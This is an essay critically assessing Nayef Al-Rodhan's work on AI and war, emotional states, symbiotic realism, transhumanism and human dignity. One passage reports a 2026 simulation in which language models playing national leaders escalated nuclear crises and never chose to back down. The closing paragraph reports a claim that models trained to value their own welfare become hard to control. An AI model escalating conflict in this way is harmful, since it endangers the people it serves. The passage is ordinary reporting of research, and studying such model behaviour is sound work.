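In *AI, War and Transdisciplinary Philosophy*, Al-Rodhan (2023) also brings in his theory of human nature, including the claim that power is addictive. He writes that states will weaponize whatever they can to dominate others. AI gives them new ways to manipulate emotion. Deepfakes can inflame the public, and once people know fakes are common, they start to dismiss genuine footage from the front as well.

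Armies can also alter their own soldiers. Al-Rodhan describes work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on brain implants and resistance to stress, and reports that mild electrical stimulation of the brain helped Air Force pilots learn faster. He expects armies to go further and programme how soldiers react and feel. He argues that soldiers with less fear and empathy would fight more brutally, which would make reconciliation harder after the war.

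This treats fear and empathy as having the same effect. A guard who feels less for a prisoner may find torture easier, but a less frightened soldier at a checkpoint may be slower to fire on a family's car. Al-Rodhan also holds that fear makes people strike first. His historical evidence is poor too. He blames the reckless use of drugs in Vietnam for many cases of post-traumatic stress disorder, estimated at 400,000 to 1.5 million, but combat also traumatises soldiers who have never taken a stimulant.

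The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that replacing soldiers with machines might make war less cruel, because a robot doesn't panic or want revenge and can hold its fire even when that risks its own destruction. Al-Rodhan mentions the hope that AI could make war less lethal, but he doesn't consider how much his own account of human emotion supports it. He objects that an autonomous weapon relies on probabilities and values fixed in advance, whereas people draw on experience, though by his account that experience has also left them with grief, hatred and wounded pride.

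His point about responsibility is stronger. If an autonomous weapon bombs a wedding, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander might all be at fault, and each can blame the others. This would remain a problem even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a human soldier.

Simulations also give reason to doubt that machines would be more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats made the other side escalate more often than comply. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Al-Rodhan warns that AI could cut commanders' decision time from hours or days to minutes, and in Payne's games a deadline made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive.

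The games suggest that a crisis can escalate without any of the brain chemistry that Al-Rodhan uses to explain why leaders escalate. They don't predict what a government would do with an AI adviser, because the models were playing a role in a game where nobody could die, and may have been imitating the thrillers and writing on strategy in their training data.

### Can a state have emotions?

In *Emotional Amoral Egoism and its Implications for Understanding Conflicts*, Al-Rodhan (2018) concludes that states, like people, are emotional, amoral and egoistic. Individuals are driven by emotion and self-interest, and they belong to nations with strong shared feelings about the past, such as China's memory of its "century of humiliation" or the American belief in being exceptional. Those feelings influence policy. A state's main goal is to survive, and Al-Rodhan thinks this is arguably the only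 goal that never changes, while the rest of its behaviour shifts with its interests and perceptions.

Al-Rodhan compares a state to a chess player with more pieces than the opponent. An observer counting pieces will expect that player to win, but the player may lose by pursuing a vendetta, taking piece for piece. His historical cases include Napoleon invading Russia out of pride and Stalin blundering into Korea out of paranoia. His *How States Act (and Feel)* (The Globalist, 2025) adds that Hitler made France sign the 1940 armistice in the same railway carriage where Germany had signed in 1918. That was certainly emotional, but France had already lost, so the example does little to explain why states go to war.

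The larger problem is that these cases are about single rulers whom hardly anyone could overrule. Al-Rodhan's best example, Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to send tanks against the revolutions of 1989, is also about one man. The political scientist Harald Edinger has pointed out how hard it is to scale emotions up from a person to a state. Al-Rodhan acknowledges the difficulty but answers that emotions can belong to a group. Schools, memorial days and national holidays teach millions of people to feel the same way about the same events.

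That explains how a public can come to share a feeling, but not whether the feeling still influences leaders' decisions after they have deliberated. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most of John F. Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing the Soviet missile sites. After days of argument, Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and later secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Al-Rodhan could reply that fear of nuclear war restrained Kennedy, and fear is an emotion. But if both attacking and holding back count as emotional, no decision could be evidence against the theory.

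In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed experiments with games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other, and found that groups generally competed harder than individuals did. In *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?*, Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher (2012) concluded that groups usually come closer to the calculating self-interest assumed in economic theory. Small groups of students in a laboratory may behave differently from a foreign ministry, but these results suggest that egoism carries over from individuals to groups more than emotionality does, whereas Al-Rodhan gives emotion the larger role.

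Al-Rodhan concedes that emotions do most damage where few or no institutions keep policymakers in check. This is plausible, and more useful than the general claim about emotions, because it predicts which states will behave recklessly. It also means that human nature explains less. If people everywhere share the same brain chemistry, the differences between reckless and careful governments must come largely from something else.

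### Competition without conflict

Realists in international relations hold that states compete for power and security because no higher authority protects them. Hans Morgenthau, the leading classical realist, traced this competition to a human lust for power. Al-Rodhan accepts the comparison between states and people but says the classical realists speculated about human nature, which neuroscience can now describe.

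That criticism doesn't apply to Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) explained rivalry by the absence of a world government, without a theory of human nature. Khalid (2025), in *Strategic Vulnerabilities in Space*, similarly explains the militarisation of space by the United States and China through technology and the security dilemma. That dilemma could arise even between two calm governments, because one state's defences can look to another like preparations for attack.

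Al-Rodhan calls his alternative symbiotic realism. Like other realists, he sees states as self-interested, with no ruler over them, but he thinks they can compete without conflict and all gain, even if unequally. In *Transdisciplinary philosophy* (2025), a Research Outreach interview, he says the approach also takes account of how much states now depend on one another. He expects states to cooperate more readily when others meet their "dignity needs", including security and justice, and to turn aggressive when others humiliate them.

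Self-interested states can sometimes cooperate without any such recognition. Robert Axelrod argued this in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), using a game that fits military AI well. Suppose two governments can each hold back a badly tested weapon or rush it into service. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, rushing earns more points whatever the other side does.

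If the game continues, each side can threaten to answer one betrayal by rushing in every later round. Suppose a government values each round *d* times as much as the one before it. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while betrayal is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good as betrayal when *d* is one half or more. So egoists can restrain themselves if they can detect cheating and care enough about the future.

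The provisos matter for AI. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues against the general idea of stability through parity, not against Al-Rodhan in particular. Its objection concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. If the first country to build it gains a permanent and overwhelming advantage, its rivals have no later chance to punish a betrayal. Each side then has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does.

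This is a serious problem for symbiotic realism, though "permanent" may be too strong. A country that lost the race would still have its nuclear missiles, unless the winner's AI could disable them.

Al-Rodhan addresses rivalry over AI most directly in *Quotes & Aphorisms*, a collection on his website, where he recommends "near-parity" between rivals. Each would need enough capacity to assess risks, verify the other's behaviour and respond to harm, so that neither could dominate, but their models would not need to be identical. He recognises that states afraid of falling behind may deploy systems they haven't tested enough. Near-parity could make this worse, because in a close race a small shortcut may be enough to take the lead.

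Relations between the United States and China offer him limited encouragement. In November 2024 the two governments agreed that only humans would have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. But this was an easy case, since neither country stood to gain from a machine starting a nuclear war. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an agreement on AI arms control. In July, Trump said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). In late August, Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva centre where Al-Rodhan works, said in GCSP's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that the two powers were "apparently exploring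 guardrails" to keep the most powerful models from malign actors.

### What he wants governments to do

In 2015 Al-Rodhan called for international norms to constrain military AI but didn't draft any. In February 2025 he called for a coalition of experts in *We Need A TransDisciplinary Coalition To Create Responsible AI*, a piece for the Munich Security Conference that appears in Sustainable History's *Geostrategy and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The next month he named the kinds of people he had in mind in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, for Oxford Public Philosophy, including philosophers, neuroscientists, anthropologists, policy practitioners and AI experts.

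Al-Rodhan proposes a coalition partly because he doubts that binding rights will be enough. Citing the law professor Eric Posner, he notes that support for human rights hasn't stopped some UN members from practising torture. But governments that ignore treaties can ignore a panel of scholars even more easily. He doesn't say who would convene the coalition or what decisions governments would have to bring to it.

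He also wants to reconcile national security and company profits with public safety. Suppose tests show that a new targeting system mistakes one ambulance in 200 for a military truck. The army wants the system now because a rival has something similar, and the manufacturer wants to be paid. Al-Rodhan would tell them to balance their interests against public safety, but he gives no rule for deciding whether the army should use the system.

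Other writers are somewhat more specific. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to general AI and suggests, among other alternatives, an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Babic and Wong (2026) want international institutions that can settle disputes over AI, and they think alliances of medium-sized states could have bargaining power. Al-Rodhan comes closest to this level of detail in his discussion of near-parity, where he calls for crisis hotlines, reports of AI incidents, safeguards against automatic escalation and human accountability.

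Autonomous weapons show how hard it is to establish a norm, even one with wide support. Al-Rodhan blames Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking a ban in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks run by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, with Russia and the United States voting against, but the resolution isn't legally binding. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Symbiotic realism would have to solve the problem that the states best able to build these weapons have the most to give up.

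### Data centres in orbit

Al-Rodhan extends the argument to space in Engelsberg Ideas' *Space and AI* (March 2026). American and Chinese companies plan to put large data centres into orbit, where sunlight is almost continuous. He expects these centres to become a strategic high ground because they could support intelligence work, military command and the training of AI. Poorer countries might supply the data and buy the services without any say in how the centres operate. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) raises a similar concern that AI will make the space market more concentrated.

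He also fears accidental escalation. A satellite that automatically changes course to avoid debris might appear to be preparing an attack, and a rival state's AI could respond before anyone had time to ask why it had moved.

Data centres are harder to cool in orbit, though Al-Rodhan lists cooling among its attractions. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a data centre there has to radiate it. At around room temperature, a square metre of panel can radiate at most about 460 watts from each side, so every megawatt of computing needs more than a thousand square metres of two-sided panel. That makes large orbital data centres harder to build, but doesn't rule them out.

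Al-Rodhan is right that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 wasn't written for AI, but existing law answers more of his questions than he suggests. He asks which authority would govern a data centre beyond any country's territory. Under the treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it. He also asks whether the launching state, the software developer or the operator would be responsible if an AI-controlled spacecraft caused a collision. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching state liable, but for a collision in space, the state is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. AI creates a gap in this rule, because it may be impossible to show that any person was at fault when software set the course.

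His recommendations for space are more concrete than those for AI on the ground. In The Globalist he calls for better coordination of space traffic, regulation of commercial operators and an end to anti-satellite weapons tests, among other measures. The United States renounced destructive anti-satellite missile tests in 2022, and other countries can check whether it complies because destroying a satellite leaves debris they can track. They would have much less evidence if a government secretly trained a military AI model.

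## Why does Al-Rodhan think transhumanism is inevitable, and what would protect dignity?

Al-Rodhan doubts that people will turn down enhancement, even though governments sometimes agree to give up a weapon. He distinguishes enhancement, which raises a healthy person's abilities above their usual level, from treatment, which restores a lost ability. If enhancement goes far enough, he expects it to produce beings who are no longer recognisably human, and he calls this transition transhumanism. Other writers use the word for a movement, including Terec-Vlad (2026), who describes it as a philosophical programme for humans to direct their own evolution.

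### The argument

He reasons in four steps:

1. Five motives drive people: power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency.
2. Enhancement promises to make these motives easier to satisfy.
3. People will therefore adopt it, even when they can see that it will harm them in the long run.
4. So a decision to abstain can't last, and transhumanism will come.

Al-Rodhan sounds more certain in some essays than in others. In *The “Sustainable History” Thesis* (2018), he wrote that people will "most likely" pursue a technology that serves the five motives. In *Neurophilosophy and Transhumanism* (2019), he wrote that they would do so "irresistibly and inevitably". The premises support only the weaker wording, because people often have a motive to do something and don't do it.

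The third step also leaves out that the same motives can be reasons to refuse enhancement. Permanency includes the wish to survive, which is a good reason to refuse brain surgery. An athlete may take pride in competing without drugs. Al-Rodhan mentions the cochlear implant, which lets about 400,000 people hear, but some deaf people decline one because they belong to a community with its own language and don't see deafness as something to fix.

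Al-Rodhan has a better argument from competition, which needs no theory about brain chemistry. In the 2018 essay he points out that athletes who refuse banned drugs are at a severe disadvantage against those who take them, and that students who use Adderall or Ritalin can concentrate for longer. People may then enhance themselves just to keep up, even if they would prefer that nobody did. But this argument also makes restraint easier to imagine, because an athlete who resents having to take drugs has a reason to support a ban, provided testers catch enough cheats.

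### Brain implants in 2026

In June, The Washington Stand's *The Next Temptation* (2026) reported that China had approved its first commercial brain–computer interface, NEO, for certain patients with paralysis. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain and detect signals when patients try to move a hand, and a motorised glove then grips for them. In the United States, Neuralink's implants have let paralysed patients control computers. The second step of the argument doesn't yet hold for healthy people, because those who can already use their hands have little reason to have surgery for these devices.

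Al-Rodhan warned in 2019 against judging enhancement by the devices then available. He noted that people could already buy kits that pass a weak current through the scalp, some for as little as $40, although it was uncertain whether they worked. Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter (2015) had pooled the research on single sessions of this stimulation in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking. The sales fit his view that people will try anything that promises an advantage, but devices with no reliable effect on thinking won't transform the species.

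In *A Neurophilosophy of Governance of Artificial Intelligence and Brain-Computer Interface*, Al-Rodhan (2020) considers implants that read the body's signals, interpret them with machine learning and respond without waiting for the user's approval. He does not object to one that measures a diabetic's blood sugar and releases insulin. But he worries that a similar device for a mood disorder, even if it worked, might stop its user from feeling sad at a funeral.

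The mood device is a good example, but it doesn't fit the rules Al-Rodhan wants. He says regulation is most urgent for devices sold for non-medical purposes, and this one is a medical treatment. It is troubling because it overrides a feeling the patient has reason to have. A regulator could address that by requiring a control the patient can adjust, whether a doctor prescribed the device or a shop sold it.

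He also expects hidden implants to damage trust. Someone might learn that a colleague of many years has an implant for staying alert. Whether this would feel like betrayal depends on the rules. Few people feel betrayed by a colleague who drinks coffee, but many would if they had lost a promotion to someone using a device the company had banned.

### Cases of restraint

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo. A third child came from the same experiment. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another such birth, although many laboratories had the tools.

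This was a fairly easy case for restraint. The fathers had HIV, but doctors could already prevent them from passing it on by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to unknown risks for little benefit to the families. People may find a safe edit that prevents dementia much harder to refuse. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced it had raised $30 million for research on editing embryos to prevent disease.

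Al-Rodhan could therefore say that the world has only delayed transhumanism. He holds that it is inevitable, and that the only questions are when and how it will happen and at what cost. But because he sets no date, no period of restraint, however long, could count as evidence against his claim.

Al-Rodhan also assumes in his own political thinking that restraint can work. In the 2020 essay on superintelligence, he writes that egoism leads to a relentless search for power "when left unchecked" by upbringing or institutions. In *How Can We Sustainably Govern Ourselves?* (Lutterworth Press, 2022), a chapter from one of his books, he adds that good government can channel the five motives into work that benefits the many. If a constitution can get a president who craves power to leave office, a law might also stop a healthy person from buying an implant. He also calls for restraint over superintelligence,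 which would offer its owners more power and profit than any implant could, so if the inevitability argument worked, it would apply to superintelligence too.

In GCSP's *Homo HURAQUS 2050* (2025), Al-Rodhan tries to reconcile inevitability with regulation by saying that the convergence of new technologies "cannot be halted, but it can be guided". This is consistent if he means only that someone, somewhere, will use enhancement, since a clinic that one country closes can open in another. But that is a much weaker claim than saying that humanity will no longer resemble its ancestors, and guiding enhancement also means halting some of it. Research Features' *Transdisciplinary philosophy and public policy*, a 2023 article by Al-Rodhan, calls for enhancement to be "safe, fair, and transparent", and no regulator could achieve that without refusing some devices.

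### Fairness, merit and authenticity

Al-Rodhan doesn't think every enhancement is unfair. Rich people will get the best ones first, and an achievement may seem unearned if a drug made it possible. But a drug can also make up for an unfair disadvantage. His example is a poor student who works several jobs and takes a drug to learn faster in the few hours left.

Al-Rodhan contrasts two philosophers' views on authenticity. Carl Elliott worries that enhancement interferes with a person's identity. David DeGrazia replies that changing even core traits is not wrong if the person freely agrees, and that the idea of an inviolable "true self" is rather romantic. Al-Rodhan thinks the main danger, which this debate leaves out, is that people will want ever stronger interventions because each one feels good.

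Some drugs do work that way, but many enhancements don't. People who have laser eye surgery rarely go back every year for sharper sight. Competition is a more likely cause of escalation. If every candidate for a job takes a stimulant, the same person gets the job and all of them put up with the side effects. But a treatment that prevented dementia would benefit each user no matter how many others took it. Regulators therefore have more reason to limit the stimulant than the dementia treatment, even though both are enhancements.

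### A shared human status

In the 2022 paper, Al-Rodhan takes up Francis Fukuyama's objection that human rights depend on everyone belonging to the same recognisable kind, so beings who were more than human might claim additional rights. Fukuyama also thinks that people's virtues may depend on their vices. Someone who could never feel jealous might also be unable to love, for example, so an engineer who removed jealousy might remove love by accident.

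In the superintelligence essay, Al-Rodhan connects this to an older dispute. Aristotle believed that some people were inferior by nature. Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered that equality comes from conventions, which require everyone to be treated alike. Al-Rodhan fears that enhancement would prove Aristotle right by making some people genetically superior.

Rousseau's answer withstands this better than Al-Rodhan suggests, because an equality that people create by agreement never depended on equal ability. A Nobel laureate, for example, gets one vote like everyone else. Allen Buchanan similarly argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that being a person is a threshold, and that those far above it have no higher moral status than those just over it. But enhanced people could ignore that argument. Al-Rodhan asks what the social contract could offer someone vastly superior to everyone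 else. People have often kept agreements because they needed or feared one another, and an enhanced elite might no longer need or fear anyone else.

Mark Alan Walker and Phil Torres hoped that more capable minds could solve problems philosophers have argued about for centuries without settling, such as free will and consciousness. Perhaps human minds just aren't good enough to solve them. Walker concluded in 2002 that "philosophy ought to abandon us" in favour of more capable beings. Torres compared the problems to a square peg and the mind to a round hole, and in 2020 proposed changing the mind to fit the problems.

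Al-Rodhan shares some of this hope but adds that such beings' conception of the good might have nothing in common with ours. Their answers would also be hard to check. Mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found, but nobody has a comparable method for a theory of free will. Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, has since come to oppose radical transformation. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) compares the ambition to replace humanity's present form to twentieth-century eugenics.

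### Longer lives and inequality

In September 2025, an open microphone in Beijing caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. Two months later, Al-Rodhan warned in *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality* (2025) that longer lives could let older elites hold on to power and wealth. If these elites could also buy better memories and stronger bodies, they might think faster than everyone else as well as live longer. Privilege would then become biological, and humanity could divide into enhanced and unenhanced castes. Countries that could keep their leaders, soldiers and scientists healthy for longer would gain an advantage over others.

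Al-Rodhan takes encouragement from the rise in average life expectancy, which was barely above 30 at the start of the twentieth century and has more than doubled since. But much of that gain came from preventing the deaths of babies and young children. Many people who reached adulthood in 1900 lived into their sixties, so the increase isn't evidence that doctors can slow ageing. He finds a better hint in the Greenland shark, which may live for 400 years and seems to be very good at repairing its DNA, though no one has yet turned that into a treatment for people.

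If such treatments do arrive, governments could guard against permanent rulers without withholding the treatments. Term limits would remove a president of 140 as surely as one of 70, and taxes on wealth during the owner's lifetime could replace inheritance taxes. But dictators ignore term limits, and their subjects sometimes have no hope of change until the ruler dies.

Al-Rodhan would welcome longer lives if everyone could have them. He also sees benefits in enhancement, including less suffering and the end of some hereditary diseases. But he expects the five motives to persist and perhaps grow stronger. He says in the same essay that enhancement may alter human nature. If so, it might instead weaken the craving for power, but the people who crave power most would be the least likely to volunteer for it.

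### The nine dignity needs

Al-Rodhan wants human dignity to guide the rules for all of this. Immanuel Kant thought of dignity as a worth that every person has and cannot lose. Al-Rodhan (2026), in *An ideal is worth nothing, unless it can be measured*, defines it instead as recognition for everyone, which societies secure by meeting nine needs. He matches them to the three parts of his theory of human nature:

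| Part of human nature | Needs that balance it |
|---|---|
| Emotion | Reason, security, human rights |
| Amorality | Accountability, transparency, justice |
| Egoism | Opportunity, innovation, inclusiveness |

Most of these describe institutions rather than individuals. "Reason", for instance, means that public bodies accept facts and arguments instead of spreading falsehoods. A person doesn't have to be good at reasoning to have dignity.

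Chile is a test case for the list. In *The Rise of Neurotechnology Calls for a Parallel Focus on Neurorights*, Al-Rodhan praised the country for a bill against the abuses and inequalities that brain technology could cause. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain activity, to delete the data it held on Guido Girardi, a former senator.

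The needs mostly support that ruling. Human rights and security favour keeping brain data private, and accountability favours a court that can make a company obey. Innovation counts slightly against the ruling, since researchers could learn from the data, but they can ask for consent.

The dignity needs are much less help with inequality. Suppose a safe implant improves memory and costs $80,000, and Chile can afford to give it to one person in a hundred. A ban would serve inclusiveness by leaving nobody behind, but it would limit innovation and opportunity. Letting the rich buy the implant would serve those two needs and sacrifice inclusiveness. A lottery might be just, but 99 people in every hundred would still go without. Al-Rodhan insists in the superintelligence essay that "each and every one" of the needs must be preserved, but a minister can't preserve them all here, and he doesn't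 rank them. Subsidies might bring the price down, as they have for many vaccines, but the minister would still need a rule for the years before that happened.

Al-Rodhan does accept trade-offs elsewhere. On OxPol, an Oxford politics blog, he says that Singapore gives its citizens the conditions for a dignified life, although it restricts free expression and political competition. He scores fifteen countries from 1 to 5 on each need. His scores for human rights and justice come from the same indicator in an index of fragile states, so that indicator counts twice. In March 2026 he proposed a Global Dignity Index based partly on asking people whether they feel heard and respected. This would measure more of what he means by recognition, but a government would still have to decide how much inclusiveness to give up for how much innovation.

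Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, criticise how writers on AI use the word "dignity", though they don't discuss Al-Rodhan. They note that people invoke dignity both to defend and to oppose robots that care for the elderly. They add that if dignity is a worth nobody can lose, it is hard to see how AI could threaten it. Al-Rodhan avoids this problem because he ties dignity to needs, which a government can fail to meet. He is more open to their other criticism, that "dignity" often stands in for more specific reasons, such as autonomy or equality, which people should give instead. In the Chilean examples, privacy and fair access explain everything that the word "dignity" would.

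### Homo HURAQUS

In December 2025 Al-Rodhan gave the name Homo HURAQUS to the being that these technologies might produce. It would combine humanoid robotics, AI superintelligence, quantum computing and synthetic biology (designing living things or altering them beyond what evolution would do). He imagines it living alongside Homo sapiens around 2050 and possibly succeeding it. It might be a partner or a rival, and he asks "by what ethical right do we assert primacy" over beings with goals of their own.

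The four parts of HURAQUS don't belong together as naturally as the name implies. Quantum computers could be much faster at certain problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking some codes, but nobody has shown that a mind would need one. A robot also doesn't need living tissue to be intelligent. Al-Rodhan sometimes calls HURAQUS an entity and sometimes a "conceptual marker" for the direction of technology, and the second description is easier to defend.

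The name also covers two different cases. A woman with a dozen implants had rights as a person before her first operation and keeps them afterward, whereas a robot built in a factory would have to acquire rights in some other way. James Hughes emphasizes this difference in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026). He is a transhumanist who defends gradual and democratic enhancement of human beings but opposes creating completely alien machine minds. He borrows an argument that the bioethicist Nick Agar had used against enhanced humans, that even a benevolent power would rule over people who couldn't understand it. Al-Rodhan's single category makes it harder to accept the implants while rejecting the robot.

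### Dignity for machines

The February 2026 essay presents dignity as "linked to intelligence and agency, not biology alone". This is hard to reconcile with Al-Rodhan's warning in the same essay about giving full moral status to machines that are neither vulnerable nor accountable. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than any human being and perhaps have more agency, so it seems to qualify for dignity under the first statement but may not under the second.

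The two positions are consistent if moral status comes in degrees. The consideration Al-Rodhan would give a machine with subjective experience could mean not causing it pointless suffering, while full moral status, with rights equal to a person's, could also require vulnerability and accountability. This makes his worry about human dignity easier to understand. Giving women the vote didn't take it from men, but a company could make a million copies of a machine overnight, and if each could vote, human votes would hardly count.

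This solution creates a problem for people with limited cognitive abilities. A man with a profound intellectual disability may never plan his own life or answer for his actions. If dignity depended on intelligence and agency, he would have less of it than his doctor, and possibly less than a chatbot. If full status required accountability, neither he nor a baby would have it. Al-Rodhan clearly doesn't want this result, since the Lutterworth Press chapter says governments must promote the view that all human beings have equal moral worth.

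He could avoid it by making vulnerability enough for full status. The man and the baby would both qualify, because others can hurt them. But a machine that could suffer would also qualify, so it would have rights equal to a person's after all, and so would a pig. Or he could say that being human is enough, while anything else has to show intelligence and agency. The phrase "not biology alone" allows that reading. But then his account would rest mostly on biology, and he would have to explain why being human matters so much. Morales Aguilera (2025), in *Human dignity versus transhumanism*, keeps the human person central in this way and rejects posthuman dignity.

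The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argued in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that people's moral standing owes a great deal to their relationships, including being somebody's child. This basis for dignity doesn't depend on what a person can do, and it fits Al-Rodhan's definition of dignity as recognition better than intelligence does. On this view, a machine wouldn't have dignity for being clever, though it's unclear what would follow if people came to love one.

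This question already affects company policy. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, though it remained highly uncertain whether they have moral status, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings...* (December 2026). He argued that models trained to think their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Al-Rodhan's distinction between consideration and full status leaves room for Anthropic's rule, which forbids cruelty without giving models the right to vote. It doesn't answer Suleyman's objection, which would hold even if the models felt nothing.
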